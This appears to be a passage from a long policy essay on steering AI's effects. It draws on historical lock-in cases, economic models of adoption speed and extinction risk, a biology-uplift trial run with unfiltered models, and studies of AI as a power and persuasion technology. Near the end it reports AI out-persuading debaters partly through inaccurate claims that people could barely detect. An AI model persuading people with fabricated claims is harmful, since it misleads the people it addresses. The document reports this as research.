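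It was much easier to foresee the good choice in 1833. The mills had been running for decades, anyone could visit one, and people didn't need a theory of economic growth to see that young children should not work in them. The 1833 law is therefore a fair example of successful steering. Garfinkel was asking about effects that someone could foresee lasting for centuries, while the reformers only needed to foresee effects on children who were already at work, so the law doesn't refute his objection. But it shows how much the objection depends on the time span. Factory reform can offer lessons to someone who wants the next thirty years of AI to go better, even if it can't help someone who wants to improve the year 2300.

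*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) argues that countries now have policy tools for guiding technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century, and have a motive to use them, though they may not have the political will. Such tools make a technology easier to control but do little to help governments predict its effects.

### Standards for electricity

Standards look like a promising way to steer a technology, because a small group can choose one early and everybody else then has to build around it, but a rival with a large practical advantage can still displace an early choice. The most famous dispute over electrical standards was whether to supply direct current, which flows one way, or alternating current, which reverses many times a second. Thomas Edison opened a direct-current station in New York in 1882. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which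 was much cheaper to send over long distances because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use. Edison was rich and famous, had started early, and campaigned against alternating current as a danger to life, but he lost within about ten years because of its practical advantage.

The current's frequency, the number of times per second that it reverses and returns, mattered less, and chance played a larger part in setting it. In the mid-1890s an electricity company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and a company in Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Each company supplied its own city, and either frequency worked well enough. Other companies in each region followed, and Japan still has two grids that can exchange power only through converters. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the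 east, including the nuclear plant at Fukushima, the converters could carry only about one gigawatt from the west, roughly the output of one large reactor. Tokyo's electricity company had to impose rolling blackouts.

An engineer in 1895 could not have known whether 50 or 60 hertz would serve Japan better, and even now the choice hardly matters. It would have helped if Tokyo and Osaka had chosen the same frequency. That benefit was easier to foresee, since an engineer only had to realize that the two systems might one day meet, but neither city's power company had much reason to think about a national grid while it was still wiring its own streets.

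Lock-in of this kind can be reversed, but doing so is expensive. In 1949, southern Ontario's public utility began a ten-year programme to convert the region's electricity from 25 to 60 hertz, which required altering or replacing motors in homes and factories. Japan could have done the same but decided that converters between its two grids were cheaper.

The two disputes suggest that steering is generally easiest when the options are evenly matched, which is also when it is hardest to say which one to favor. Edison could not tip a contest in which one option was clearly better. The contest between 50 and 60 cycles would have been easy to tip, but no one had a good reason to prefer either side. The exception is a case like Japan's, where the benefit comes from settling on a common standard and almost any standard will do.

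### How light-water reactors won

Nuclear power offers a clearer case of a few people setting a lasting course, though it is not a general-purpose technology. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. The economist Robin Cowan asked in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) why the light-water design had won even though many people considered it inferior.

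His answer begins with the US Navy, which needed a compact reactor for submarines and put most of its effort into a light-water design. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that nuclear energy had peaceful uses, and adapting the Navy's design was the fastest way to get one. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme, led the team that built the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It began producing electricity in 1957.

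After that, light water's lead reinforced itself. Companies learn to build a design more cheaply with each reactor they complete, so the design with the most orders improves fastest and attracts still more orders. American manufacturers sold light-water plants at home at attractive fixed prices in the 1960s, and the US government helped promote them in Europe. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, light water was too far ahead. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-and-graphite design for light water.

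Rickover and a few officials therefore had a large influence on an industry that has lasted for 70 years. This is compatible with Garfinkel's objection. They chose a good reactor for submarines, but they had little time to consider whether they had chosen a good one for power stations, and no reliable way to find out. It is still hard to tell, because the claim that another design would have been better compares a technology that had decades of investment with others that had much less, and nobody can observe how those others would have done with more.

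In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a programme to develop five types of reactor, which is close to what Croy would recommend for a technology whose future is so uncertain. This wasn't enough to keep the options open, because the Navy was already backing one of the five. Keeping them open seems to require some protection for those that are behind, which costs money when it is least clear that the money is well spent.

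### Would faster change make AI easier to steer?

A natural reply is that AI will not resemble any of these cases. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, for example, Ngo guesses that faster change and more concentrated power will make AI's effects easier to influence.

The reasoning seems to be that when a technology spreads over a century, thousands of firms and dozens of governments adopt it, and no single one matters much. If it arrives within a few years, however, whoever is ahead may gain a large lead before the others can respond. The outcome then depends on a few organisations, and persuading, regulating or working for them is easier than redirecting a whole economy. Rickover was in a somewhat similar position on a small scale.

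Garfinkel largely accepts that AI would be easier to steer than earlier technologies if it advanced suddenly. A reader told him that his comparison with farming and industry is weaker the faster AI progresses, because if the first AI as capable as a human became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have had an enormous effect. Garfinkel agreed. He added that a sudden, centralised advance might make one political community far stronger than the others, which would remove the competition that made earlier revolutions so hard to steer. Values and institutions might also last longer in a world that ran mainly on AI.

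But speed also leaves less time to learn. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that gradual progress gives people warning, because they see small failures before large ones and can do useful research and set up institutions before the worst problems arrive. He admitted that warning isn't sufficient, since people have had plenty of it about climate change and still haven't done enough. Even so, he thought it much better to know that the climate will change by a certain amount over a certain period than to wake up one day and find it different.

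Ngo's reply therefore gives a reason to think influence is more likely, but it doesn't make it clearer how to use that influence. In Collingridge's terms, a fast transition shortens the period in which people can see the effects of a technology and still change it easily. Whether speed helps on balance depends on how much people know at the start. Someone who already has a sound plan for making AI go well should prefer a fast transition in which only a few people need to adopt it. A slower transition is better for someone who expects to learn the plan by trial and error, even though more competitors will be involved. Concentrating decisions in a few people also helps only if they are the right people, and it gives an outsider no leverage if they won't listen.

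Ngo's argument concerns how fast the change happens once it begins, but Garfinkel thought that when it begins matters too. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks could have done nothing useful about nineteenth-century electrification. If AI's largest effects are only a decade or two away, the systems that cause them will probably resemble present ones, and people at least have roughly the right concepts. If the effects are much further off, early work is more likely to address the wrong problems, though it may also have more influence because fewer people are working on the problem and politicians have not yet taken sides.

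### Garfinkel's later view

Garfinkel still thought people should work on AI. Even in the 2018 talk, he said that AI stood well above most other causes because it offered at least some plausible ways to improve the long-run future and hardly anyone was working on them, though he knew of no sure way. Answering readers after the 2020 interview, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he considered low for his field but still "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

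He has since made it his career. By 2025 he was executive director of GovAI, a research organisation that advises decision-makers on AI, and he wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* that its work had "never been more important". One would expect a director to tell donors this whether or not he still worried about leverage. A better guide to his views is Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a podcast interview from soon after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023. One of the hosts asked him why a "center for the governance of the Industrial Revolution" would have failed and his own would not.

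He began by conceding most of the point. There may be nothing people can do about some of the risks. Countries that hesitated to industrialise were at a disadvantage and became easier to colonise, and AI could put similar pressure on countries that hold back from automating work. An international agreement might relieve the pressure, but it would have to last more or less forever. If people in the Near East had somehow agreed to ban farming for 5,000 years, someone would eventually have broken the ban.

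He thought the risk of AI systems getting out of human control was different. Governments and companies all want their AI systems to do what they intend. If researchers find reliable ways to make a system safe, or just to tell whether it is safe, competitors have a reason to use them, whereas no competitor had a reason to give up farming. The outcome depends on whether researchers find these methods before anyone builds dangerous systems, and either outcome might last. If the methods come first, people can use safe systems to defend themselves against unsafe ones, and if they come too late, the damage could be permanent.

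This meets all of Garfinkel's own conditions for leverage, using a premise about AI that would make no sense for steam. But it assumes that safety requires little enough sacrifice for competitors to want it. Garfinkel gave a reason to doubt this in the same interview, saying that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released chatbots early, while the chatbots still made things up, for fear of losing the search market. He could not imagine a company releasing a system that it thought had an even chance of killing everyone, but found it easier to imagine one ignoring a speculative 0.25 per cent chance.

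## When is it better to adopt a new technology slowly?

Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, and Croy answered that nobody can say how much to spend on this without some idea of what might go wrong. Economists deal with this problem by assuming a chance that a technology is harmful, a size for the harm and a chance of being able to undo it, and then working out whether people would do better to wait. The same formula works for AI, a pesticide or a dam, although the result may differ for each.

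### The value of waiting

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explained the reasoning with a piece of land that its owner can either preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land in the first period can still develop it in the second, after finding out how much each use is worth.

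Fisher admitted that generations of analysts, himself among them, had simply replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average. This leaves out the advantage of choosing after learning the facts. If P is the second-period benefit of preserving the land, D is the benefit of developing it, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

value of waiting = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

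An owner who learns the values of two uses, P and D, before choosing between them can expect E[max(P, D)], while one who has to choose beforehand can expect only the larger of E[P] and E[D]. The difference is never negative, even if the owner is indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 units of damage per period. A period of use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 units on average. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful, even if no one has used it.

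If people can reverse their decision, they should adopt the technology now. Their expected payoff in the first period is 2. In the second period, they keep the technology if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and drop it otherwise. The total is 10, while waiting is worth only 8 because it gives up the first period's payoff.

If a planner can't reverse adoption, adopting now is worth 2 + 2 = 4, and waiting is still worth 8. Waiting again gives up 2 in the first period, but in this case it avoids a 20 per cent chance of a net loss of 30 in the second, which is worth 6. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 2, the average value of using the technology in the second period, and would adopt at once.

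The size of the harm matters too. If the harm from a bad technology were 20 per period instead of 40, irreversible adoption would be worth 6 + 6 = 12, and people should adopt now even though they could never go back. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better only if the harm is more than 30.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a regulator may also have a reason to wait before imposing one. In the example, a delay that turns into a permanent ban is worth nothing, so waiting for a period beats irreversible adoption only if the chance that the delay will become permanent is less than one half.

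### When people learn only by using the technology

The example assumes that people can learn whether the technology is harmful just by waiting. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for the value of waiting, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody can learn whether the technology is harmful without using it, people who wait know no more in the second period than in the first. Their expected payoff is then only 2, so adopting immediately is better, even if it is irreversible.

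| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| By waiting | No | 4 | 8 |
| Only by use | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Only by use | No | 4 | 2 |

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argued against proposals to delay AI because some harms are hard to assess without real use. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

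People don't have to choose between adopting a technology everywhere and not adopting it at all. In Gans's model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. With the figures above and irreversible adoption, it is best to start with two thirds of the economy, which is worth about 4.7. (The formula printed in Gans's manuscript gives five sixths, worth 4.5, but it doesn't match the manuscript's own payoffs, which give two thirds.)

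A trial can be worthwhile even for people who expect the technology to do more harm than good. If the chance of harm is 26 per cent, a period of use is worth −0.4 on average, so nobody should adopt the technology if using it can't teach them whether it is harmful. But adopting it in half the economy first, then expanding if no harm appears, is worth 1.35.

Trials in Gans's model have to cover two thirds or half of the economy because small ones reveal little. If a trial in 1 per cent of the economy were enough to reveal the truth, it would be worth 7.96, almost as much as learning by waiting. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in development. That is good advice for harms that show up in a small experiment, such as a medical program misreading scans. It works less well for effects that depend on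 how everyone else behaves. A trial in one school might show that pupils use a chatbot to cheat, but it would not show what happens to exams and jobs once every pupil has one.

Learning by use also requires that people survive to apply what they learn, which they would not if the harm were human extinction. Gans was mostly concerned with harms that have precedents, like lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, and he kept them separate from fears about a future AGI.

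### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a "disaster", which means it turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors then switch back if they can, but some are stuck with the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

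People in this model learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

A sector should switch once the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector will be stuck with the technology, times the value of everything it would then lose. Safer sectors therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up as people become more confident.

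The most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, since a program that writes better also writes better disinformation. If the damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's output, faster growth eventually means that fewer sectors should have adopted it by any given date.

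In the example, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. There are two reasons, and both involve the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the value of future benefits and losses, which is 4 per cent a year here. First, faster improvement increases the losses from a stuck sector. If the sector loses 1 unit in the first year and the loss then grows with the technology, the total loss in today's value is about 71 units when the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and 500 units when it improves by 3.8 per cent. Second, although the benefits of a safe technology also grow, starting is less urgent because more of them lie far in the future. Giving up the first year loses about 1.4 per cent of their total value at the slower rate and only 0.2 per cent at the faster one. Full adoption should take about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster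 one.

The direction of this result is more believable than the number of years. The losses are so large because the growth rate comes close to the discount rate and stays there forever. The model doesn't work for growth above the discount rate, since the total value would be infinite. The direction depends on large damages that grow with the technology. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. A better light bulb doesn't do more damage in the wrong hands, so this argument doesn't justify delaying it.

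Acemoglu and Lensman leave open whether early adoption would help people learn or increase the risk. They add that if rules can prevent misuse directly, faster adoption may become the better choice.

### When other people bear the cost

Even if waiting is best for society, it may not be best for the firm making the decision. In the two-period example with irreversible adoption, suppose that the firm bears only half of the harm and other people bear the rest. The firm then counts a harm of 20 instead of 40. To the firm, adopting now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 8, so it adopts now. Society gets 4 instead of the 8 it would have got from waiting.

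The usual remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm that the firm doesn't take into account. Acemoglu and Lensman find that such a tax works if the government can set it separately for each sector. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. It gives the best result only if the sectors where the technology would do the most damage to society are also those where it would do the most damage to the firms using it.

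A tax that is the same for every sector can lead the wrong sectors to adopt a new technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Under a uniform tax, the platforms will be among the first to adopt, though they should be among the last. A better rule, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a "regulatory sandbox", would bar the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and let the others choose freely. They prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full social cost, some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation. They also prove that adding a tax can improve it further.

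A regulator writing such a rule has to know which uses are dangerous before the damage occurs. Another option is to make firms pay for harm afterwards. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that legal liability works better than advance restrictions in many of the cases he models. But liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay, so it is a weak defence against the very large damages for which Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay.

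### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers human extinction, a harm that no court could compensate. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. People choose only how long to use AI, and they learn nothing by waiting. If they survive, they keep the living standards they have reached.

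Jones compares the 10 per cent rise in consumption from one more year of AI with a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000. The risk therefore costs 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the cost of the risk then equals the gain. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the cost is 12 per cent from the outset, so they should never start.

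The length of time until they should stop depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. With a value above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. For an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, Jones gets these results:

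| Risk aversion | Years to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The difference is just as stark in a second model, where people take the whole risk at once and AI then makes consumption infinite. Jones finds that with a risk aversion of 1, any chance of extinction short of certainty is worth taking. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a chance of at most about 7 per cent, because they are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility. Jones considers the first result unappealing, and economists generally prefer values above 1.

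He found one important exception, which is when AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. This is because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and because people are weighing one risk of death against another.

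This comparison treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people disagree, and their view could lead to more caution. His model also leaves out work on safety, which might make the technology less dangerous while people wait.

*The A.I. Dilemma* is about AI, but its formulas would apply to any technology that raises growth and might kill everyone. The steam engine's extinction risk was presumably close to zero, so the model gives no reason to stop. Arguing that AI deserves more caution than the steam engine would require showing that AI's extinction risk is higher.

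*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs growth against existential risk in a similar way. It concludes that society is spending far too little on AI safety, even assuming well-being has no ceiling. But it takes growth rates as given, so it can't determine how fast the economy should grow.

### Speed limits and time for safety research

People can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a model of a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, but it may also care less about harm to others, or gain more than its share from success, so it tends to go too fast. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

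Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go faster. It doesn't need to stop the firm from going more slowly, because the firm is more eager to go ahead than society is, so any reason good enough to slow the firm down is good enough for society too.

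The equations are not specific to any technology, and the result holds whatever extra information the firm has. But the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. A poor estimate of either could make the speed limit much too high or too low.

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to add this to their model, and Li Gan (2026) centres a model of AI on it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and making it safer. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling of about 1 per cent, but can't delay progress by more than a year because a rival might catch up.

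At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, so the regulator can allow 30 months at most. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it below the ceiling would mean halving the danger nearly six times. If all of the laboratory's computing power went to safety, this would take about 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as this, the regulator can't keep both promises.

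Delay has an advantage in this model that it lacks in the others. The laboratory's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts a year late it can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. A plan that puts safety research first has an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works. Gan compares this with a 75 per cent risk at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The model's other main inputs also rest on that group's judgements.

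### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Four things do most of the work in these models: whether people can reverse adoption, how bad the harm is, how people learn about it, and who bears the cost. Changing any one of them can change the answer in the two-period example. The models use these values for them and for the other main inputs:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
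| Chance that a sector is stuck after a disaster | 50% | Assumed by Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Damage after a disaster | 1 to 5 times a sector's output | Assumed by Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Average time until a disaster, if one is coming | 20 years | Assumed by Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Part of the damage that firms bear | The square root of the social damage | Chosen by Acemoglu and Lensman as an illustration |
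| Chance that a disaster is coming | 20% | Twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts |
| Extra growth from the new technology | 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year | Taken from the range of a 2023 forecast |
| Extinction risk | 1% or 2% a year | "Completely made up", according to Jones |
| Value of a year of life | 6 times yearly consumption | Typical estimates for the United States |
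| Time for safety research to halve the danger | 2.9 months | Fitted by Gan to the AI Futures Project's judgements |

Only the value of a year of life is supported by much evidence, and it describes people rather than AI. The survey of experts measured their beliefs about the risk, not the risk itself. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values in their model are hugely uncertain, and Gan says nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

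Despite these gaps, the models are useful because they clarify what each side has to explain. Anyone who wants AI to spread quickly has to say whether people could undo a bad result, and anyone who wants a delay has to say what people would learn by waiting. But the models can't show that AI needs more caution than other technologies without better numbers for both AI and the technologies it is compared with.

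A criterion has to be checkable before any harm occurs, and of the four quantities that matter most, reversibility is probably the easiest to check that early. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall model weights it has published. It is much harder to tell in advance whether schools or banks could stop using AI after relying on it for ten years.

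## Which dangers of AI would any powerful technology bring?

Rohin Shah thought it unclear why misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes values should be dangers of AI in particular. Adamczewski, who examined all three in 2019, thought they were rarely large enough to count as existential. All three have precedents in older technologies, so the question is how much AI would add to them.

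### Misuse

A powerful technology lets people do more of what they want, and a few people want to do harm. In December 2016 a terrorist drove a hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. Designers can sometimes limit such misuse without knowing who will attempt it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) note in *The Machinery of Power* that the lorry stopped unexpectedly early because its automatic brakes had detected the coming collisions.

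Someone attacking with a lorry can kill only the people it can reach. Far deadlier attacks, such as releasing an engineered disease, have so far needed skills that few people have. AI might supply those skills, and the number of capable people greatly affects the chance of an attack. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million (an invented figure), that chance is about 1 per cent with 10,000 capable people and above 99.99 per cent with ten million.

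Textbooks and the internet spread skills too, so anyone who claims that AI is worse has to show that it helps a would-be attacker more than the internet already does.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone, with no training in the techniques, on five tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

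The main result was that four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. A modest benefit therefore seems more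 likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

The participants' experience fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI came to think less of the AI as the weeks passed. The models often gave them wrong answers on the task of analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial can't show whether a 1.4-fold benefit would carry over to the number of people capable of an attack. If it did, 10,000 capable people would become 14,000, and the chance of an attack would rise from about 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. That would be a serious harm, but of the same kind as the internet's. The trial also left out steps that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating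 their result as a worst case. Researchers can repeat the trial with newer models, so they can measure this danger before anyone suffers from it.

### War between great powers

New technology can make war more likely by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Each side then fears that waiting will be fatal, even if neither wants a war. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes how nuclear weapons came close to creating this situation. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis than they did later. Both superpowers then became able to retaliate after an attack, largely because missiles on submarines are so hard to find, and neither could expect to make itself safe by striking first.

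AI might make hidden missiles easier to find by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Bostrom cites research suggesting that progress in AI, remote sensing and missile delivery already threatens nuclear deterrence, particularly for countries with small arsenals.

But older technology has done this too. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time during the Cold War, the United States knew exactly where the Soviet Union's missile submarines were. No war followed, perhaps because the Soviet Union had other missiles or didn't know how exposed its submarines were. AI could make such searches cheaper and more reliable, which is a difference in degree. The remedies also mostly concern the weapons. In 1985, for example, the Soviet Union deployed missiles on road-mobile launchers, which were harder to attack than missiles in fixed silos.

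AI could also help keep the peace. A commenter on AI Impacts' list of arguments suggests using it to spot treaty violations in satellite images. Whether AI makes war more or less likely overall probably depends on which of these uses arrives first and which countries have them.

### Values and competition

Competition can spread a practice that almost nobody likes, as in Garfinkel's account of farming. Child labour in British textile mills is another example. A mill owner who stopped employing children would have faced higher costs than his rivals, and the 1833 law removed much of that disadvantage by applying to most of his rivals too.

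AI might make this worse because competition has so far given rulers and employers some reason to look after people. Armies needed healthy recruits, and factories needed workers who could read instructions. If machines did nearly all the work, a country that neglected its population would lose much less. Steam engines replaced human muscle but didn't have this effect, because people still had to tend them.

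This would be a larger difference than those for misuse and war, but it depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, which even a very powerful technology might not do. In reply to the argument that AI will intensify harmful competition, AI Impacts also notes that AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear.

It is also hard to say beforehand which changes in values would count as erosion. A hunter-gatherer might have thought farming was a disaster, but few descendants of the farmers would agree. Anyone who wants to prevent erosion has to decide which values to protect, even though people may later be glad to have lost them. It is easier to agree on a narrower aim, such as making sure people keep enough political power to object to changes they dislike.

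### Is AI especially good for controlling people?

AI Impacts lists two replies to the argument that AI may give a few people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic. One is that human values might be fairly similar, especially after long reflection. The other is that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans.

That reply doesn't distinguish power over nature, which a tractor gives a farmer, from power over people, which a prison gives a government. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is especially useful for gaining power over people. They call it a "general-purpose power technology", by analogy with general-purpose technologies in economics, because it can help one person control another's behaviour in many settings.

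According to the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A can do this by restricting what B can do, by rewarding or punishing B, by giving B instructions, or by persuading B. All of these methods require A to gather information about B, work out what it means, and act on it.

AI mainly helps to interpret the information. A speed camera can compare a car's speed with a limit and send a fine, because the rule is a number. Older software could not judge whether someone among rioters was taking part or just trying to reach the shops. AI can attempt such judgements about millions of people, using video, speech and text. Shevlane and Dafoe add that it can identify people by their face, voice or walk, and predict how they will respond to a threat, a reward or a message. They accept that these judgements may be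 inaccurate or biased, but point out that the results may still be good enough for whoever wants to control people.

#### The telegraph

The telegraph also shifted power from officials abroad to their governments at home. Diplomats had needed wide freedom to make agreements because letters home took too long. With the telegraph, governments could follow negotiations closely and send new orders. An American admiral complained that a commander in Asia had become "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire".

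But the telegraph strengthened one method of control, giving instructions, much more than the others. It carried messages without interpreting them, so a government that wanted to block dissent or find disloyal subjects still needed people to read the messages. AI is a more general tool of control than the telegraph.

#### Bureaucracy

Bureaucracy is a much harder test, because officials with files can do everything on Shevlane and Dafoe's list. They can withhold permits, pay pensions, impose fines, issue orders and print propaganda. Machines made them better at this work long before AI. The United States took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but only two to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census with machines that sorted punched cards. In 1911 the British state used similar machines to compare the number of children in each household with the father's occupation, because officials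 worried that the working classes were growing too fast. A commenter on the AI Impacts list recalls that the Nazi government processed its 1939 census on machines from IBM's German subsidiary and used the results to identify people of Jewish ancestry.

Shevlane and Dafoe give earlier examples of general-purpose power technologies, including writing, cameras, computers, and walls with doors and locks. The label places AI in a group of technologies that deserve watching, but it doesn't distinguish AI from the others.

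AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could remove a limit on power that punched cards only loosened, the need for officials. Officials cost money, and they can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or carry it out slowly. A government that wanted to read everybody's letters would once have needed a huge staff, some of whom would have had doubts. AI could read the letters with hardly any staff and, if it follows its instructions, without refusing.

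The limit would not vanish altogether. A ruler also needs resources such as money and legal authority, which, as Shevlane and Dafoe explain, AI's skill at interpreting information doesn't provide. People would still have to make the arrests, for example. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that spreading AI widely need not spread power widely, because states and large firms already have most of these resources, and AI will be a "force multiplier" for them in many areas. They say little about which of these actors would gain most, though anyone deciding whom to restrain would need to know.

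### How persuasive is AI?

Of these methods, only persuasion now has good experimental evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

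The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive.

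AI seems to have out-persuaded the debaters by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

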